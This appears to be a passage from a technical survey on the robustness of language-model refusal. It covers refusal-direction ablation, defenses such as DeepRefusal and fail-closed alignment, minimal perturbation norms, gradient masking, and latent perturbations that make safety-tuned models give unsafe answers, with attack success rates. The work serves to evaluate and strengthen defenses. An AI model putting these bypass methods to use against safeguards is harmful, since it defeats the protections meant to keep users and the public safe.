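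After DeepRefusal training on Llama-2-7B, removing the original chat model's direction never succeeded as an attack, but removing the direction recomputed from the trained model succeeded 36.9% of the time. The Llama-3 runs show the same pattern at a lower ablation probability of 0.3, where removing the original direction succeeded 11.1% of the time and removing the recomputed one succeeded 73.5% of the time. Training had made the model resist the loss of the original direction, but the model still depended heavily on the recomputed one.

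Fail-closed alignment tries to prevent this by repeating the process. "Fail-closed" in engineering describes a system that defaults to the safe outcome when a part fails. In each of ten rounds, Coalson and Hong find a new refusal direction, remove it together with all the earlier ones, and train the model to keep refusing. In Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions raised the attack success rate from 0% to only 1%. In a comparison model whose training removed only the latest direction each round, it rose to 97%. But when they used optimization to find one new direction in the fail-closed Llama-3-8B model, removing it succeeded 17.0% of the time. Removing a new direction computed from mean activations never succeeded, so the apparent strength of the protection depends on how researchers look for the direction.

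Results for each defense also vary a good deal between papers. This table gives the success rate when researchers remove a direction computed from mean activations in Llama-3-8B.

| Training | Yu and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Coalson and Hong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 53.3% | 92.5% | 92.0% |
| Refusal training that includes harmful openings | not tested | 77.7% | 2.0% |
| Embedding-space training | 36.5% | not tested | 0.0% |
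| LAT | 45.0% | 91.0% | 51.5% |
| ReFAT | 10.4% | not tested | not tested |
| DeepRefusal | not tested | 0.2% | 16.0% |
| Fail-closed alignment | not tested | not tested | 0.0% |

LAT lowered the success rate by 8.3, 1.5 or 40.5 points, depending on the paper. Yu and colleagues set the removed component to its average on harmless inputs, while the other two groups set it to zero. The three groups also chose directions and judged answers differently, and sometimes trained the models differently. A single ablation result is therefore a poor basis for ranking defenses.

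A low score can also come from excessive refusal. Coalson and Hong's embedding-trained Llama-3 gave no harmful answers after they removed the direction computed from mean activations, though the attack succeeded 13.5% of the time when they removed an optimized direction. The same model answered only 18% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, while the original model answered 98%. Their fail-closed model answered 92%, so its low score is better evidence of robustness.

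These scores are all weak evidence about legibility. ReFAT, DeepRefusal and fail-closed alignment all train the model to refuse with a direction removed, so if removing that direction later has little effect, the training has worked as intended. The model might now recognize harm in several ways that people would understand, or it might rely on cues nobody would think of. To find out, researchers could check whether the new directions keep their labeled effects on other datasets, or whether directions for concepts outside the training, such as sentiment, became easier to interpret.

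Of the ten directions Coalson and Hong analyzed, the first five were more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones. The last five were hardly active on either. Coalson and Hong suspect that the model learned in the later rounds to refuse partly through nonlinear operations that a search for directions would miss.

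## The smallest perturbation that flips a behavior

Steering and ablation test one chosen direction at a time, so a defense can look strong until someone finds a more effective direction. The minimal perturbation norm is the length of the shortest perturbation in any direction that changes a given behavior, so it doesn't depend on which direction someone chooses to test. If an input's minimal norm is 4, the input is perturbation-resistant at every radius below 4 but not above it.

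### The norm for a linear readout

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, defined this norm for image classifiers. For an activation h and a behavior B, the same definition reads

$$r(h)=\min_{\delta}\|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad B(g(h+\delta))\neq B(g(h))$$

We can solve this exactly if the behavior depends on a linear readout. Suppose a model refuses whenever w·h + b is positive. A disturbance reaches the boundary when w·δ = −(w·h + b). The size of w·δ can't exceed ‖w‖‖δ‖, and it equals that product only when δ points along w or directly against it. The shortest disturbance therefore has length

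$$r=\frac{|w\cdot h+b|}{\|w\|}$$

For example, take w = (3, 4), h = (3, 4) and b = −5. Then w·h + b = 25 − 5 = 20 and ‖w‖ = 5, so r = 4. The smallest disturbance is (−2.4, −3.2), which moves h to (0.6, 0.8), on the boundary. Any further step in that direction stops the refusal.

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to the hidden states of language models. Its linear detector flags instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document, and the "latent robustness radius" is the distance from a harmless activation to the detector's boundary. This is the smallest change that flips the detector's output, but the language model's own behavior may change at a different point.

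Doubling h and b in the example gives a readout of 50 − 10 = 40 and r = 8, although every decision stays the same. Norms are therefore comparable only relative to the size of the activations. Dividing by ‖h‖ gives 4/5 = 0.8 before the doubling and 8/10 = 0.8 after it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues likewise divide each norm by the length of the input before averaging. As with a probe's margin, this division doesn't correct for a stretch along w alone.

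### Searching in a real network

Real networks have curved boundaries, and no formula gives the distance to them. DeepFool approximates it by using the linear formula repeatedly.

1. Compute the gradient at the current point and treat the network as linear there.
2. Use the formula to find the shortest step to the approximate boundary.
3. Take that step, and repeat until the classification changes.

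The method then lengthens the disturbance by 2% to make sure it crosses the decision boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that the procedure is greedy and may miss the shortest disturbance. The length it finds is therefore an upper bound on the minimal norm, and a poor search makes a model look more resistant than it is.

A search method can greatly overestimate the smallest perturbation that flips a behavior. On the same image classifier, GoogLeNet, DeepFool found perturbations averaging 0.0019 of the input's length, while a method that takes a single gradient step gave 0.047, about 25 times as much. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is an average and the second is one fixed size that fools 90% of images.

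In a language model, whether an answer counts as a refusal depends on the generated text, which has no useful gradient. A search for the smallest perturbation therefore has to optimize a substitute, such as the probability of a particular answer. The smallest perturbation that changes the substitute may not be the smallest one that changes the behavior.

### Gradient masking

A search can also fail because the gradients are useless, a problem known as gradient masking. If we multiply both w and b by 1,000 in the refusal example, the boundary doesn't move, and r = 20,000/5,000 is still 4. But if a logistic function turns the readout into a probability of refusal, that probability rounds to exactly 1 on a computer, and the gradient of the loss rounds to zero. A search that follows this gradient never leaves its starting point, so the model seems impossible to disturb.

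Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses for image classifiers from one conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They got around six of the seven completely and the other partially. They did not find masking in the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. They also list five warning signs:

- A one-step search does better than one with many steps.
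- A search without access to gradients does better than one that uses them.
- Disturbances of unlimited size still fail on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds flips that the gradient search misses.
- Raising the size limit doesn't raise the success rate.

The third sign appeared in circuit breakers, a language-model defense. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) report in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that a better search raised measured attack success against two models trained with this defense from 15.7% and 9.6% to 100%.

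Random sampling is a weak check on whether a gradient search has found the smallest perturbation that flips a language model's behavior. In 4,096 dimensions, even the best of 100,000 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.07 with the direction of the smallest perturbation. If the boundary between behaviors is flat, a perturbation along that random direction must be about 15 times as long as the smallest one to flip the behavior. Random sampling could therefore find nothing at moderate sizes even if the gradient search had failed badly.

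Passing all five checks doesn't rule out masking either. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that the checks may not catch every case, and *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. Elimadi's test on GPT-2 compared one-step and ten-step losses, which covers only part of the five-check list.

Another check, which uses no gradients, replaces all of one prompt's activations at a layer with those of a second prompt that has the same length but produces a different behavior. From that layer on, the model computes exactly what it would have computed for the second prompt, so the behavior flips. The distance between the two sets of activations is therefore an upper bound on the norm of the smallest behavior-flipping perturbation to all tokens at that layer. If a search returns a larger norm, it has failed to find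 the smallest perturbation.

### Why a large norm is not evidence of concepts

The minimal norm by itself measures only resistance to perturbation. A model that refuses long requests could have a larger minimal norm than one that refuses harmful requests.

Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, trained an image classifier with an added term that rewards larger values of this norm, and varied the term's strength. The classifier first gives each of 312 named bird attributes, such as beak shape, a value between 0 and 1, then uses a linear readout of those values to choose among 15 species.

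| Strength of the added term | Accuracy | Reported norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.1 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |
| 0.3 | 54.9% | 49,129,937 |

The last two norms can't be real distances to a different answer. Two lists of 312 numbers between 0 and 1 are at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. If the classifier names more than one species, replacing a bird's attributes with those of a bird it assigns to another species changes the answer, so the true minimal norm can't exceed 17.7. The enormous values more likely come from a problem with how the norm was calculated than from attacks becoming infeasible, which is how Sridhar interprets them.

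Even the believable increase, from 0.46 to 14.30, is not evidence of better concepts, because the attributes had the same names throughout and the added term rewarded only distance from the boundary.

### Comparing the concept direction with the shortest one

A comparison of two norms could be more informative. Let c be a unit vector for a concept, such as harmfulness, and let θ be its angle to w. Moving a distance t along c changes the readout by t(w·c), which equals t‖w‖cos θ. If we move in whichever sense brings the readout closer to zero, the behavior flips at

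$$t=\frac{|w\cdot h+b|}{\|w\|\,|\cos\theta|}=\frac{r}{|\cos\theta|}$$

Dividing the minimal norm by this concept norm gives |cos θ|. A ratio of 1 means the concept direction is also the shortest way to flip the behavior. A ratio near 0 means the behavior depends almost entirely on something else. Doubling h and b doubles both norms, so the ratio doesn't change.

In the worked example, let the first coordinate represent harmfulness, so that c = (1, 0). The cosine between c and w = (3, 4) is 3/5 = 0.6, so the concept norm is 4/0.6, or about 6.7. Training that only makes the model more resistant might double h and b, as before. The minimal norm would then rise from 4 to 8 and the concept norm from about 6.7 to 13.3, but their ratio would stay at 0.6.

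Now suppose training instead ties refusal more closely to harmfulness by changing the readout to w = (4, 3) and b = −4. With h = (3, 4), the readout is again 20 and r is again 4, but the cosine is 0.8 and the concept norm falls to 5.

| Effect of training | Minimal norm | Concept norm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| More resistance only | 8 | 13.3 | 0.6 |
| Closer tie to the concept only | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
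| Both | 8 | 10 | 0.8 |

The last row shows why both norms are necessary. Harmfulness has more influence on the model's behavior in this row, but the rise in the concept norm from 6.7 to 10 might on its own suggest that it has less. Steering efficacy can mislead in the same way.

This argument is based on a linear model, and no published study appears to have made the comparison in an adversarially trained language model. The argument could fail for several reasons.

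Researchers must compute the concept direction without using the behavior under test. If they compute it by comparing requests the model refuses with requests it answers, it will lie close to w in any model, and the ratio will be high even if the representation is not concept-like. A better comparison would use requests that people have labeled harmful or harmless and that the model treats alike.

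Any error in the estimated direction lowers the ratio. Suppose the true concept direction has a cosine of 0.8 with w, but the estimate includes an irrelevant component of equal length at right angles to both. The ratio then falls to 0.8/√2, or about 0.57, although the model hasn't changed. The error may not be visible in the outputs. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 86 to 94% of a random disturbance has no effect on outputs, so many different vectors steer a model about equally well. The ratio could therefore rise after training just because the direction has become easier to estimate.

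A poor search has the opposite effect. Researchers can find the concept norm fairly accurately by trying increasing lengths along a single line, but finding the minimal norm requires searching thousands of dimensions. If the minimal norm is 4 and the concept norm is 8, but the search finds only a disturbance of length 6.4, the ratio appears to be 0.8 instead of 0.5. Gradient masking could therefore make a model look more concept-like. A ratio above 1 would at least reveal that the search failed, since the shortest disturbance can't be longer than one already known to work.

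A single direction may also be too narrow for a concept as varied as harmfulness. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) defines a minimal norm for disturbances restricted to a chosen subspace, which would allow several directions at once. It also shows that if the boundary is flat or gently curved, the shortest disturbance within a random m-dimensional subspace is about √(d/m) times the unrestricted minimal norm, where d is the full number of dimensions. This gives a baseline: a single random direction in 4,096 dimensions has a typical ratio of about 1/64, or 0.016. A concept ratio of 0.1 would be low compared with the made-up numbers above but well above chance.

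Finally, a model may stop refusing only because its output has become incoherent. *Steerable by Design* (2026) steers several models away from a concept, using disturbances with up to twice the norm of the activation. At the largest norm, every model had lost most of the concept and nearly all of its fluency. The paper therefore compares methods only at strengths where a reply keeps at least 80% of its original fluency. A flipping norm for refusal needs a similar rule, because otherwise it may measure the size of disturbance that makes the model incoherent.

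### Disturbing safety-tuned models

*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often disturbances to hidden layers turn a safe answer into an unsafe one. The study tested 12 open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on 100 harmful requests. Each run disturbed one layer, repeating the disturbance for every generated token, and the runs covered every layer in turn. Another language model judged the answers.

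Gu and colleagues call their disturbances small, but they rescaled each one to match the mean and spread of the activation it was added to, which makes it exactly as long as that activation. By comparison, the embedding attacks on GPT-2 used 5 to 10% of the average embedding length. Gu and colleagues also used a fixed size, so their results show how often behavior changes at that size but not the smallest size that would change it.

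Random disturbances at the most sensitive layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced unsafe answers to 41% of requests. Disturbances based on the model's gradients raised this to 82%. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 45% and 74%. Gradient-based disturbances also produced more unsafe answers than random ones in Qwen's base model (73% against 55%), but slightly fewer in Llama's (64% against 69%). Chance accounts for some of these gaps, since the rate for random disturbances on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ranged from 42% to 65% across three random seeds.

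Gu and colleagues also report that, with random disturbances, 89% of requests to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and 96% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave an unsafe answer at one or more layers. This measure gives the judge one chance per layer to make a mistake, and the judge agreed with human labels only 79% of the time. If it wrongly flagged 5% of safe answers, independently at each of Llama's 32 layers, it would count 81% of requests as failures even if every answer was safe. Real errors are probably not independent, but the single-layer figures are still easier to trust.

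The results also suggest that the flat-boundary formula fits poorly at this size. If a random disturbance as long as the activation flips a refusal across a flat boundary in a model with 4,096 dimensions, the shortest disturbance that flips it should be only about 1/64 as long. A full-length disturbance in the right direction should therefore be far more than enough, but the gradient-based ones failed on 18% of requests. The boundary may curve, a single gradient may point the wrong way, or the model may produce nonsense, which the judge is instructed to count as safe.

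Gu and colleagues then trained six models to give their original safe answers despite random disturbances at sensitive layers. They call this layer-wise adversarial patch training, but it doesn't search for worst-case disturbances, so it is closer to the noise-trained control that Casper and colleagues used. After 20 training steps, they averaged the new weights with the old ones, choosing the mix so that accuracy on a common-sense test fell by no more than 5 points. The table gives the rate of unsafe answers at each model's most sensitive layer, on held-out cases from a collection of earlier successful disturbances.

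| Model | Before | After | Share of new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33% | 20% | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 60% | 28% | 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44% | 25% | 0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 36% | 13% | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 20% | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35% | 30% | 0.1 |

Sensitivity fell in every model, most of all in the two that kept half of the new weights. The most sensitive layer also changed each time, for example from layer 14 to layer 19 in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, so testing only the original layer would have overstated the improvement. These results are reasonable evidence of resistance to random disturbances but provide little evidence about the worst case. Gu and colleagues tested no concept directions, so the ratio is unknown.

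### Random, concept and worst-case directions

Other recent experiments compare the effects of different kinds of direction at equal length, mostly in models without adversarial training. Random directions usually have much less effect than the others. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tested whether models could identify where in a text researchers had added a concept vector to their activations. With random vectors of the same length, Qwen was correct in 0.84% of trials, Llama in 6.71% and Gemma in none, far less often than with concept vectors.

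*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) includes a stricter control, using questions that a model answered correctly in their original wording but incorrectly after rewording. Moving an activation back toward its value for the original wording repaired 16 of 37 failures. Random directions of the same length worked in none of 148 attempts, and directions from other questions with the same correct answer letter worked in 10 of 148. The useful direction was therefore mostly specific to the question, and only a small part of its effect came from pushing the model toward a particular letter.

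Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested worst-case changes to text in *How Perturbations Propagate*. They found that token replacements chosen with gradients disrupted all six of their GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models more than random replacements at the same positions did.

A named direction doesn't necessarily predict behavior. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) studies models that became broadly malicious after narrow fine-tuning, and adds a few random tokens to the end of their prompts. Neither an activation's distance from the fine-tuning data nor an existing "misalignment" direction reliably predicted how the tokens would change the models' behavior, so a concept ratio based on that direction could easily mislead.

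The results also depend on the random baseline. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and uniformly random directions don't reflect this. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that, with an improved baseline, SAE reconstruction errors no longer seemed to have an unusually large effect on GPT-2's predictions.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, use the average difference between randomly paired activations as a baseline that takes this into account. They compare it with SAE directions, directions optimized to have a large effect, and directions for 33 named concepts, such as gender, tense and refusal. They rotate an early activation toward each direction without changing its length and record the angle at which the model's later activations start to change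 substantially. Below that angle, in a region they call a plateau, the later activations hardly change.

They then mix two directions. Let s₁ and s₂ be the sizes of the disturbance along each, and a₁ and a₂ the sizes at which each alone ends the plateau. They fit the exponent p in

$$\left(\frac{s_1}{a_1}\right)^p+\left(\frac{s_2}{a_2}\right)^p=1$$

If p is 2, the model is no more sensitive to the two directions than to mixtures of them. If p is larger, a mixture has to go further than either direction alone. In Gemma-2-9B, p averaged 2.42 for concept directions, 2.28 for SAE directions and 2.21 for the optimized ones, compared with 2.05 for the random differences and 2.03 for uniformly random directions. For concept directions, p was also above 2 in five other models. As the researchers rotated the concept directions toward random ones, p fell steadily to about 2.

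The effect is modest. At p = 2.3, the median for concept directions, an even mixture has to be only about 5% longer than a single direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that imperfect concept directions make the measured p lower than the true value, and in a toy model with known features they measured p between 3 and 3.4. They measured the total change in later activations, which may occur without a change in any named behavior.

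This exponent could still be useful for studying adversarial training, because the formula divides out the model's sensitivity to each direction. Training that made a model more resistant in every direction equally would increase a₁ and a₂ but not change p. If p rose for human-labeled concepts and stayed near 2 for random differences, the model would distinguish those concepts more sharply from their mixtures. But a high p doesn't prove that a direction is a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with high exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.
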